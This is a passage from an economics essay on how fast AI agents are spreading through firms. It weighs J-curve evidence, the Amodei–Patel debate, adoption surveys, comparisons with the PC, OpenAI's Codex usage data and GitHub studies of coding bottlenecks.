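Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt tested the idea on firm-level data in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002). They studied investment in IT, workplace reorganisation, and new products and services. If these changes are complements, firms that make one should tend to make the others too, and the changes should raise output by more together than the sum of their separate effects. For example, if computers alone added 2% to output and reorganisation alone added 1%, a firm that did both might gain 6%. The researchers found evidence of both patterns. They also found that firms making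 these changes employed more skilled workers, and the managers they surveyed believed that IT had given workers more autonomy.

A sceptic could reply that well-run firms buy better computers, organise work better and produce more, without any of these causing the others. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen found a way to test part of this objection, starting from the contrast between the United States and Europe. Computers cost about the same in both places, and Europe's computer and chip makers had a surge in productivity similar to that of their American counterparts, but European industries that used computers heavily did not. American firms might have done better because of conditions in the United States, such as its large market, lighter regulation or tougher competition. If the reason was instead how they were run, their branches in Europe should do better too.

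"Americans Do IT Better" compared American-owned workplaces in Britain with those owned by other multinationals and by British firms, using data on more than 11,000 workplaces. In its model, a 1% increase in computer capital raises output by α + σO percent. α is the effect when O is zero, σ is the amount each unit of O adds, and O measures how well a firm's management suits computers. If σ is above zero, the same percentage increase in computer capital raises output more in a firm with more suitable management.

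The American-owned workplaces used more IT and got more output from it, especially in the industries behind the American surge. Takeovers gave stronger evidence, because a takeover changes a workplace's management but not its country or industry. Bloom and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the study that IT became more productive in British workplaces after American multinationals bought them, but not in similar workplaces bought by multinationals from other countries.

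Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen then used a smaller dataset from seven European countries to test which management practices mattered. American firms scored higher on people management, meaning how a firm hires, promotes, rewards and dismisses staff. These practices accounted for most of the Americans' advantage in using IT. The researchers claim only that the practices work well with computers, not that they are better in general. American buyers may still have picked establishments that were about to improve anyway, since researchers can match establishments only on characteristics they can see. But this explanation is less convincing because it requires that other buyers didn't do the same.

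Both studies support the premise that computers were worth more in firms organised to use them. But neither shows how long firms took to reorganise, or whether their measured productivity dipped in the meantime. Those are the parts of the J-curve that matter most for a forecast.

### Telling investment from waste

Suppose the redesign in the worked example fails. The firm's measured output is 90 for two years and then returns to 100. Until the third year, its figures match the successful firm's. A dip followed by a rise above the original level supports the J-curve model, but a dip alone fits a failed investment equally well. If a technology is hardly in use, as computers may have been in the 1980s, weak productivity may also have nothing to do with it.

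Disappointing productivity figures are not in themselves a promising sign, as Europe shows. Its growth in output per hour slowed from 2.3% a year in 1980–1995 to 1.4% in 1995–2006, just as American growth was speeding up. An observer in 1998 could have taken this for the bottom of a J-curve, but no surge had come by 2006. Part of the slowdown may have occurred because labour-market reforms brought less skilled people into jobs. European firms also invested less in IT, so Europe does not refute the model, which predicts a surge only if firms make the investment.

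It is similarly uncertain whether AI is following a J-curve. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote that the United States was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase", while Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, said there might or might not be a J-curve for AI. Ma (2026) reported both views in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. Imas (2026), in *What is the impact of AI on productivity*, treats the J-curve as one of several explanations for weak national figures. Others include poor training and tasks that AI does not speed up, because these tasks hold back the rest of a job.

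Researchers can narrow the possibilities by measuring intangible investment directly instead of inferring it from a dip or from share prices. In *Unveiling the J-curve*, Bijnens, Konings and Putseys did this with records of what Belgian firms bought from one another, including software, design, training and organisational advice. They found a J-curve within individual firms, and returns on these purchases well above those on ordinary capital. Their data also show another way the error arises. A firm that hires consultants to redesign its work usually records the fee as a cost of that year's production, like electricity or paper, so its measured inputs rise and its productivity appears to fall, even if none of its own staff have left their usual jobs.

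With measurements like these, researchers could test the J-curve. The model predicts that firms that spend heavily on redesigning their work for agents will at first fall behind similar firms that do not, then pull ahead once their spending levels off. If the heavy spenders are still no more productive several years later, the spending was probably wasted and the dip was a real loss. An equal dip in firms that had spent almost nothing on reorganising would also count against the model. Researchers would have to decide beforehand how many years to allow, because the model does not specify when the gains should appear and its defenders could always ask for more time.

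## The case that agents will spread in years

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI will spread through the economy much faster than any earlier technology. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews researchers on his podcast, thinks that agents able to do whole jobs would spread even faster, but that nobody has built them yet. Both reject the idea that diffusion must take decades, but Amodei attributes much of today's low use to the time organisations need to approve and set up agents, while Patel attributes it to what agents can't do.

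### Amodei's two exponentials

In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei described two fast exponentials, meaning quantities that multiply by a similar factor each year. One is the models' capability, and the other, which trails it, is their spread through the economy.

Amodei's example is Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. It is easy to set up, so he sees no technical reason for a developer at a large company to start later than one at a start-up. Yet start-ups adopt such products many months before a large food company does. At the large company, lawyers have to review the purchase, security and compliance staff have to approve the tool, and someone has to give everyone access. Its leaders have to decide it is worth perhaps $50 million, then explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will start using it.

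Even a short delay can make use look rare when capability is growing quickly. Suppose the work that agents could usefully do, C, grows tenfold a year, and the work they actually do, U, follows the same path L years later. Then

U / C = 10^(−L)

With a lag of six months, firms use agents for about 32% of the work agents could do. With a lag of one year the figure is 10%, and with two years, 1%. Rare use therefore doesn't prove that diffusion will take decades. But nobody can measure C well enough to work out the lag from it.

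Amodei is less sure about the second exponential than the first. He thinks models as capable as "a country of geniuses in a data center" could arrive within one or two years. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two later, or possibly five, though he doubts it would take that long. He expects some benefits, such as new drugs, to come more slowly because they still have to be manufactured and approved by regulators.

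### What Anthropic's revenue shows

Amodei's main evidence is Anthropic's annualised revenue, which is what recent sales would total if they continued for a year. By his account it grew about tenfold in both 2024 and 2025, and he guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) gives a figure for July, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives the company's own figure for October. The last column of the table shows what annualised revenue would have been if it had kept growing tenfold a year from $10 billion.

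| Date | Annualised revenue | Tenfold path from the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | about $0.1 billion | |
| End of 2024 | about $1 billion | |
| End of 2025 | $9–10 billion | $10 billion |
| End of July 2026 | over $65 billion | $38 billion |
| End of October 2026 | about $81 billion | $68 billion |

Anthropic was still ahead of the tenfold path in October, but its growth had slowed sharply. Revenue rose by at most 25% in the three months after July, while tenfold annual growth requires 78% a quarter. At the slower pace, annualised revenue would reach about $94 billion at the end of 2026 and $225 billion a year later, far below the $1 trillion that another tenfold year would bring. Growth in quarterly revenue also slowed, from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, when revenue reached $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the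 third quarter*). Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off the third-quarter increase, so use probably grew somewhat faster than revenue.

Revenue is a poor measure of how widely agents have spread. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as before. Total quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September, so most of the growth seems to have come from existing customers using more, not from new customers. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue.

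Some spending is also wasteful. A consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). Anthropic overtook OpenAI in number of business customers in April, so part of its growth may be business taken from a rival.

Amodei has a large financial interest in persuading people that AI will spread quickly. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and Fortune reported that its seven co-founders were splitting about $200 billion almost evenly. His doubts are therefore more informative than his optimism. Although he was confident about the models, he would not risk the company on how soon customers would pay for them. He told Patel that if Anthropic bought enough computing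 for $1 trillion of revenue and took in only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt.

### Patel's argument from hiring

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) calls slow diffusion "cope", a comforting excuse for models that lack the abilities most jobs require. His argument runs as follows:

1. An agent that could do a knowledge worker's whole job would be easier to take on than a person. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes and share what other copies of it had learned. Employers often can't tell how good an applicant is, but they would have to vet the agent only once, because every copy is the same.
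2. Firms hire people all the time, despite the trouble and risk, and pay knowledge workers tens of trillions of dollars a year.
3. If agents could do these jobs, firms would therefore take them on quickly and spend trillions of dollars a year on them.
4. Firms spend far less than that.
5. So agents cannot yet do these jobs.

Patel supports the first premise with a comparison from Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher. Byrnes points out that skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into an economy straight away, and argues that an agent with the same abilities could do whatever they do.

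Amodei accepts this modest conclusion, since he doesn't think current models match people in every area either. Patel also claims, though the five steps don't establish it, that models mainly lack the ability to learn on the job. A human video editor spends months learning what Patel and his audience like. When Patel asks a model to pick the best clips from a transcript, it does "a seven-out-of-ten job", and he has no lasting way to help it improve. In an earlier essay, Patel (2025) draws on more than a hundred hours of trying to build such tools, and denies that stodgy management explains why the largest American companies had not transformed their work with AI.

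Agents can already write notes for their next session, but Patel thinks notes are not enough. Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026) compares relying on notes to teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners, each of whom plays once and leaves written advice for the next. No beginner will play well on the first attempt, however good the advice. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that continual learning is important.

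The first premise is the weakest. Hiring people is easy partly because societies have spent centuries developing arrangements such as employment contracts, professional licences and rules about who pays for an employee's mistakes. Even an excellent immigrant surgeon may have to wait for a licence. Few such arrangements exist for agents, so an agent as able as a person could still be harder to hire.

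The facts behind the fourth premise are also changing. In December 2025 Patel estimated that AI companies earned about one ten-thousandth of what fully capable models could earn. By October 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue alone was about one six-hundredth of the $50 trillion he gives for wages. The gap is still huge. It is shrinking quickly, but that doesn't show who is right, because better models and organisations catching up would both shrink it.

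### Amodei's reply

Amodei answers Patel with the example of Claude Code. Start-ups and large companies can buy the same agent, so its abilities can't explain why large companies start using it months later. This is a good answer to the claim that diffusion is "cope", or only an excuse. It does not show that the delay is long, and Patel said he would accept a slight slowdown, so the two are closer on this than the word "cope" suggests.

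Amodei and Patel disagree more about learning. Amodei says that programmers rarely complain that Claude Code lacks a year's experience at their company, because it can read the company's existing code. A model can take in about a million tokens at once, which he compares to days or weeks of human reading. Patel replies that programming is unusual because the code already contains so much of what a newcomer needs.

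Amodei thinks AI could earn trillions of dollars a year without learning on the job as people do, though he sees a good chance that developers will give it that ability within a year or two. Patel wrote in December 2025 that matching people at learning on the job might take another five to ten years. If Patel is right, agents could spread quickly through programming and still be of limited use in jobs that people learn mostly by doing.

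### How agents could supply their own complements

Agents could also avoid some of the delays that slowed the spread of electric motors and client/server computing, because they can do part of the work of fitting themselves into a firm. People had to redesign factories to suit electric motors, and off-the-shelf software did little for the organisations that Bresnahan and Greenstein studied. An agent can write software for one company's unusual system, question the staff and write the manual they lack. Firms would then have to do much less of the programming and documentation that co-invention requires.

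Companies that use agents would still need people to agree on changes and authorize them. Suppose an insurer has three regional offices that approve claims in different ways. An agent might describe all three procedures in a few days, but the managers still have to agree on one, and each may want to keep their own. Amodei gives a smaller example of a company that has to rewrite an old program that checks new code before release. Claude could rewrite it, he says, "but I have to tell the model to do that." Someone has to notice the problem and have permission to fix it.

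Agents run over devices and networks that people already have, so users don't need to install new equipment, another complement that earlier technologies required. A new model can reach Iowa and Alabama on the same day, whereas hybrid corn reached Iowa first.

But much of the physical investment has moved to the suppliers. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, and expected to incur about half of it by the end of 2030. Amodei says data centres take a year or two to build. Nolan reports that Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter and blamed it mainly on expensive computing bought under short-term contracts. A shortage of computing could therefore slow the spread of agents even among willing customers.

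Easy delivery also doesn't determine who is liable for an agent's mistakes. If an agent pays the wrong supplier $200,000, the customer, the software vendor and the AI company may each think another should bear the loss. A cautious finance director may wait to adopt agents until a contract or an insurance policy settles this.

Finally, firms can upgrade agents without reinstalling them. A firm that has connected an agent to its accounts can often switch to a new model through the same connection, whereas a railroad that wanted a better locomotive had to buy one. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models six months old or less.

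But users won't automatically trust a better model, because it may make different mistakes from the old one even if it makes fewer. A bank that spent months checking how an agent assesses loans might have to repeat some of the checks before using the next version.

Learning on the job would make upgrades harder. Patel points out that a programmer can now start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code. If agents accumulated months of experience in a firm, switching to another company's agent would be like dismissing an experienced employee and training a new one. Copies at different firms would also learn different things and keep changing, so vetting the model once would no longer be enough. Learning on the job, which Patel thinks agents lack, would therefore undermine one of his reasons for expecting agents to be easier to take on than people.

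How long the remaining obstacles last depends partly on how useful agents become. Amodei says many large companies already take shortcuts in their usual purchasing process because Claude Code makes them so productive. If that is common, better models will shorten delays that Narayanan and Kapoor think models mostly can't affect. A firm can hurry its own lawyers and managers, but it has much less control over courts, insurers and regulators.

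### How to tell the arguments apart

Amodei and Patel can both explain why agents are still rare in most firms, but their arguments lead to different predictions if either the models or the organisations stay the same.

| Situation | Prediction from Amodei's argument | Prediction from Patel's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Models stop improving, but organisations keep adapting | Use keeps growing as slower firms catch up | Use levels off at what current agents can do |
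| A much better model arrives, but organisations stay the same | Use jumps first in firms that have already approved and connected agents | Use jumps quickly wherever the model can now do the job, including in firms new to agents |
| Models improve but still cannot learn on the job | Revenue can still reach trillions of dollars a year | Revenue stays well below that |

The first situation would be the clearest test, but it is unlikely while companies keep releasing better models. Researchers could approximate it by following firms that keep using one version of a model. If those firms gave it more and more work over two years, its abilities could not have been the only limit on its use.

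New releases offer more frequent tests. Azhar thinks new models are key to setting off Anthropic's growth, which seems to favour Patel. But most of that growth appears to come from customers who had already passed the legal and security reviews, and they would also respond first if Amodei is right. Firms that had never used agents would be a better test. If they adopted a new model within weeks, without new training or a change in how they buy software, a missing capability had probably been holding them back. If start-ups adopted it at once and large firms with similar work took another year, the delay would have come from the organisations.

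## Whether AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies

Amodei expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it is spreading even as fast as the personal computer (PC) did. Surveys don't settle how far AI has spread so far. Reputable surveys available at the end of 2025 gave figures of 18%, 41% and 78% for how much of the American economy used AI.

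### Why surveys of the same economy disagree

The three figures appear in a Federal Reserve note from April, Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. The 18% is the share of firms that used AI, from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The 41% is the share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs, from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. The 78% is the share of the workforce employed at firms that use AI, including workers who don't use it themselves, from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of senior executives.

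Suppose an economy has ten firms. Nine employ 10 people each and one employs 210. If only the big firm uses AI, and 90 of its staff use it, then 10% of firms use AI, 30% of workers use it, and 70% of workers work at a firm that uses it. The American economy is similar in that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but employ only about 27% of workers, and the largest firms are the most likely to use AI.

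Allen thinks this kind of difference explains much of the gap, but it can't explain all of it. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted the Census rates by firm size for October 2026. Weighting those rates by employment gives about 34%, less than half of what the executives reported almost a year earlier.

The reported rate of AI use also depends on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". This was meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. Since then it has asked about use "in any of its business functions". A bakery that used ChatGPT only to write its adverts should have answered no to the first question and yes to the second. With the new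 wording, the reported rate rose by 159% in manufacturing but by only 47% in professional services, perhaps because a factory is more likely to use AI in its office than on its production line.

Surveys also differ in how much use they require to count someone as a user. In November 2025, 41% of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey used generative AI for their jobs, 35% had done so in the previous week, and 12% every day. Some published figures measure use by households rather than individuals. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports that 57% of Americans had used AI tools by June 2025, but the Census survey behind that figure counted any use by anyone in the respondent's household over two months.

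Finally, the estimate depends on who answers the survey. Executives may feel pressure to say that their firm uses AI, while about a tenth of the businesses in the Census survey said they did not know. Allen recommends the Census figure for the share of firms that have adopted AI and the Real-Time Population Survey for the share of workers who use it. He treats the executives' answers as an upper bound on how many people have access to AI at work.

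### The latest figures

The Census series began in September 2023, when 3.7% of firms said they used AI. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, recounts that the figure had reached about 10% by late 2025 and then jumped to about 18% when the survey question changed. Joining the two series would make it look as if AI use had nearly doubled within a few months.

Under the broader question, the share rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Bureau then had to change the wording again because an executive order had renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". Since 19 October it has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with the old name in brackets and a new list of examples. The first two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name does not seem to have changed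 the answers much. The share of firms that don't know whether they use AI has reached 13.9%, but nobody has established a link to the new name, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026).

The table sets the latest Census figure beside those from two surveys of individuals. The Gallup figures come from Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*. Most of those from the Real-Time Population Survey come from Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*

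| Survey | Date | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, firms | Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function in the last two weeks | 25.0% |
| Gallup, employees | Third quarter of 2026 | AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup, employees | Third quarter of 2026 | AI at work every day | 16% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, workers | May 2026 | Generative AI for their job | 45% |
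| Real-Time Population Survey, workers | Second quarter of 2026 | Generative AI for their job in the past week | 39.2% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, adults aged 18 to 64 | May 2026 | Generative AI at work or elsewhere | 62% |

Even surveys that ask similar questions get different results. A study by Gallup and two other organisations found that 28% of employees use AI at least weekly (Chalfant, 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*), compared with 39% in the Real-Time Population Survey. The Real-Time Population Survey recruits from a panel of people paid to answer online questionnaires, who may be more willing than most to try new software. But its earlier figures for ChatGPT closely matched those of a survey that chose addresses at random and included people without internet access. Bick and colleagues think their own figures are, if anything, too low, because people may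 not notice AI built into other software.

All these series are rising, but none is close to universal use. The share of firms using AI grew by about two-fifths in less than a year, with the question's wording unchanged, so there is no sign in these data that adoption has stalled.

### The comparison with the PC and the internet

Bick, Blandin and Deming ran the first nationally representative American survey of generative AI use in August 2024 and have repeated it every quarter since (*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*). They modelled their questions on those a government survey asked about computers between 1984 and 2003, which makes the two sets of answers unusually easy to compare.

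An early version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* made headlines by reporting that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while the PC had reached only 20% within three years. (Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a summary of later work by the same researchers, now gives 45% for August 2024.) The early version concluded that AI had spread faster overall than either the PC or the internet, but only about as fast as the PC at work.

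Narayanan and Kapoor object to this comparison in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A PC cost thousands of dollars in today's money, while anyone with a phone can open a chatbot for free. The comparison also ignores how much time people spend using each technology. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month counts as an adopter, just like someone who used a PC every evening in 1984. They write that, depending on the measure, AI may well have spread much more slowly than the PC did.

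AI's low price helps explain why it has spread quickly, but it doesn't overturn the result. In David's threshold model, a technology that costs less is worthwhile for more people, so it spreads faster. Price would also explain why AI's early lead was so much larger outside work. In 1984, employers bought the computers used in offices, but families had to buy their own.

The same adoption rate would be weaker evidence of usefulness for AI than for the PC. A household that paid thousands of dollars for a PC must have expected a lot from it, whereas someone who tries a free chatbot may expect almost nothing.

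It is fair to say that generative AI has reached people faster than the PC did, as long as the comparison is limited to chatbots and counts users rather than benefits. By May 2026, three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, 62% of adults used generative AI, about three times the PC's share at roughly the same age. Survey error could not plausibly account for the whole gap. The starting dates are debatable, but Apple and others were already selling small computers to the public in 1977, and an earlier starting date would make the PC's spread look even slower.

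ChatGPT reached people who already had computers and internet connections, so its faster spread doesn't show that people or organisations change their habits faster now than they did in the 1980s.

### Hours of use

The objection about hours is harder to dismiss. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that generative AI assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of American work hours in August 2024. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. The researchers changed their answer categories after August 2024, so the increase since late 2024 is more reliable than a comparison with the August estimate.

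These figures are rough because workers choose from ranges of time, such as 15 minutes to 1 hour a day. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, explains that the published series uses the midpoint of each range. Someone who chose that range and used AI on all five workdays spent between 1.25 and 5 hours on it, but is recorded as spending a little over three hours.

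The share of all work hours in which people use AI is roughly the share of workers who use it multiplied by the share of their own hours they spend on it:

share of all hours = share of workers using AI × share of those workers' hours

Breadth is the share of workers who use AI, and intensity is the share of their work hours they spend using it. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, intensity equals the published share of all work hours spent using AI divided by the published share of workers who use it.

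| | Late 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used AI for their job in the past week | 26.3% | 39.2% |
| Share of all work hours assisted by AI | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of users' own work hours | about 16% | about 16% |

Total use therefore rose by about half, and nearly all of the increase came from new users. The averages don't show that people who already used AI now rely on it more, which is what FRED Blog concludes. Bick and colleagues also find that weekly hours of AI use per user at work have been flat since late 2024.

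Average use could stay flat even as experienced users do more with AI, if millions of beginners who use it lightly join each year. Bick and colleagues find that people with more experience use AI for more of their tasks, and that people who use it for one kind of work are more likely to use it for others. They suggest that learning to use AI takes a one-time effort, which people make for an obvious use before finding others. Daily use has also grown, from 8% of workers in mid-2025 to 16% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gallup.

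Many users spend only minutes a day on AI, though the average is higher. Sixteen per cent of a 40-hour week is more than six hours, or over an hour a day, but heavy users raise that average a lot. In the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives, the most common answer was up to one hour a week, and a four-country study that draws partly on the same survey found an average of 1.5 hours among executives (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026, *Firm Data on AI*).

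The surveys also show which tasks workers use AI for. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick and colleagues identified each worker's occupation, listed its ten most important tasks, and asked which ones the worker did and which AI regularly helped with. They pooled answers that nearly 14,000 workers gave between August 2025 and May 2026. AI use was highest for reading technical documents, where 61% of the people who do that task used it, and almost as high for preparing research reports. Nobody in the sample used it to drive a truck or collect specimens from patients.

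AI use at work has been called "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers use AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% use it in only about one in six. No single task has 70% of workers using AI for it. Two programmers may do much the same work, one with AI and one without. Ratings of which jobs AI could help with only partly predict where it is used. Clerical workers, for example, use it less than the ratings predict, possibly because of privacy rules or modest technical skills. Only 8% of receptionists use it.

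A fair comparison of intensity would also need the hours that people spent on early PCs, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not give. About three times as many people use AI as used the PC at a similar age, so for the PC to have had more total use, as their argument requires, the average PC user must have spent more than three times as long on it as the average AI user spends on AI. If AI users average six hours a week, PC users would have had to average more than 18. A typist with a word processor could easily have reached that, but a family with a home computer probably didn't.

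The comparison of hours therefore remains undecided. Three-fifths of adults use AI, but it is involved in about one-sixteenth of the country's work. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that headline adoption rates exaggerate how much work has changed, even if AI has had more total use than the PC had at the same age.

### Chatbots and agents

Almost all of this evidence is about chatbots. Bick and colleagues tell respondents that generative AI creates text, images, audio or video "in response to prompts", and give ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. The Census question mentioned "virtual agents", but the latest version makes clear that these are for customer service. On the main questions in both surveys, someone who supervises agents all day gives the same answer as someone who asks a chatbot to polish one email.

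The best figures on how many people use agents come from the companies that sell agents. In the Codex study by Johnston and colleagues, under 1% of OpenAI's individual users and about 17% of its users in organisations had recently used Codex, the company's agent, in June 2026. If those shares applied to the 45% of American workers who use generative AI for their jobs, between less than 0.5% and about 8% of all American workers would have been using Codex. The range is very rough, because OpenAI's customers are not representative of American workers and many people use other companies' agents. But it suggests that only a small minority of workers used agents in mid-2026, when nearly half used some form of generative AI.

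Intensity of use can grow even when the number of users doesn't, because an agent can produce far more text than a person could read. If 100 people each ask a chatbot ten questions a day and get 500-token answers, together they use 500,000 output tokens a day. If one of them also gives an agent five tasks a day that each take 100,000 tokens, the total doubles.

Revenue can grow faster than user numbers for the same reason, at least where customers pay by the token. A monthly subscription has a fixed price, but a firm that pays for usage pays more when it gives an agent more work. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew more than eightfold in the first ten months of 2026, apparently mostly because existing customers used more, while the share of American firms using AI grew by about 40%. Allen points out that a few fields, such as software engineering, could account for much of the demand for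 tokens. Revenue can therefore grow fast while agents remain rare in most of the economy.

Token counts tend to overstate the intensity of agent use, but reported hours understate it, because Bick and colleagues ask workers how long they spent "actively using" AI. A programmer who spends ten minutes describing a task and then leaves an agent to work on it for six hours would report only the ten minutes. As people move from chatbots to agents, the measured hours could fall even while AI does more of the work.

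A better measure would be the share of a firm's work that agents complete and people accept, such as the proportion of insurance claims that agents settle or invoices they pay without anyone redoing the work. Some firms could calculate this from their own records, but no national survey collects it.

The PC is a simple benchmark for how widely agents are used. Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Code and Codex in 2025, so agents would match the PC's early pace if 20% of American adults used them by 2028. It is too early to tell whether they will. Chatbots passed that level easily, but this is weak evidence that agents will too, because anyone can try a chatbot in a minute, while an agent is of little use until someone gives it access to files and systems and a job worth doing.

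## Whether agents still need organisations to change

OpenAI supplies much the same agent, Codex, to individuals, other organisations and its own staff, which provides the closest thing to a test of whether agents need organisations to change. In June 2026 almost everyone at OpenAI used it, compared with about 17% of users in other organisations and hardly any individuals. Johnston and colleagues infer that use depends on people's surroundings as well as the agent's abilities. If so, firms may have years of reorganising ahead of them however good the models get. But if people make little use of agents mainly because agents can't yet do enough, the next few models could make much of that reorganising unnecessary.

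### The same agent in three settings

The study draws on OpenAI's records up to 11 June 2026. Its six authors all work for the company, two of them as contractors. They used software to sort samples of requests by type of task, so they didn't have to read customers' messages. They classed each person as a developer or not by what that person mostly asked for, so a lawyer who mainly used Codex to write code would count as a developer.

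The number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, and fastest outside software. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the number of non-developers using it had grown since August 2025 by 189-fold in organisations, 137-fold among individuals and 12-fold at OpenAI, which started from a higher base. The first two multiples are large partly because hardly any non-developers used Codex in 2025. Among legal staff at customer organisations, the average user still produced only 1.9% of their output tokens with it.

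Comparing people who do the same job is fairer. The average engineer at OpenAI produced 99% of their output tokens with Codex, while the average engineer at a customer organisation produced 26.8%. OpenAI designed Codex for engineers, so a lack of capability in Codex can hardly explain this gap.

Other differences could explain the gap in agent use between OpenAI's engineers and its customers' engineers. OpenAI's engineers have no usage limits and know the models well. Customers' engineers can also choose a rival agent, which OpenAI's records would miss. Someone who writes all their code with Claude Code and asks ChatGPT an occasional question would appear in those records as using no agent, and this alone could account for much of the gap. OpenAI would also gain if customers believed they could catch up with its staff by changing how they work, and outsiders can't check the records.

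A comparison between OpenAI's departments avoids most of these problems, because the staff share an employer and pay nothing to use the tools. By January 2026 the engineers had moved more than half of their AI use to Codex, while the legal and recruiting teams hardly used it. Codex's share of those teams' AI use then rose slowly to about 20% by early April and jumped to about 75% within a month. OpenAI was running training sessions and collecting regular feedback during this period, which supports the inference about surroundings. But it was also extending Codex from programming to general office work, so the agent and the organisation improved at the same time, and it is impossible to tell which caused the jump.

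Teams with no technical background went from almost no use to heavy use in about four months. Most firms would probably take longer, because their non-technical staff, such as lawyers, can't ask the people who built the agent for help.

Changing tools is also a smaller step than reorganising work. A better sign of reorganisation is whether people supervise several agents at once, which is far more common at OpenAI than elsewhere. In one week in June, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI had five or more agents running at once, while about two-thirds of users elsewhere never had two. Even at OpenAI, the median employee had Codex working for only 2.5 hours on 11 June.

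The study shows that users' surroundings matter, but it doesn't show whether they matter more than the technology's capability. Wharton Human-AI Research's *From Asking to Doing* therefore goes too far when it concludes from the study that adoption depends less on the technology than on how well an organisation is set up to support it. Individual users provide a check, because most of them have no managers or training programme behind them. In a small sample of individual Codex users, the share who gave it a task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more, by the software's estimate, rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. Better models and the users' own practice must explain most of that increase.

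### Why speeding up one stage may change little

An organisation can use agents heavily and still gain little, if they speed up only one stage of its work, just as drafting a building-permit application instantly barely shortens the wait for the permit. Let f be the share of total time that a stage takes, and k the number of times faster it becomes. The new total time, as a fraction of the old, is

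T = (1 − f) + f/k

If a software team spends 40% of its time writing code and an agent makes that ten times faster, T is 0.64, and the team can produce 56% more in the same hours. If writing code took no time, the team could produce 67% more. Both figures assume the programmers can spend the time they save on the other stages. If separate reviewers check the code and they were already busy all day, the team's output won't rise, and unreviewed code will pile up.

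Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for such bottlenecks in the work of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They studied tools that complete a line as the programmer types, agents that work under the programmer's supervision, and agents that work alone. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table gives the combined effect of all three kinds of tool at each stage of production.

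| Stage | Output after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, which they measure by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. To describe how the gain shrinks, Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between the code that reaches a stage and the human effort there, which measures how far more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. They put it at 0.25, which is low. If the supply of code grows by a factor A while human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage then grows by a factor of

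G = [θA^(−3) + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

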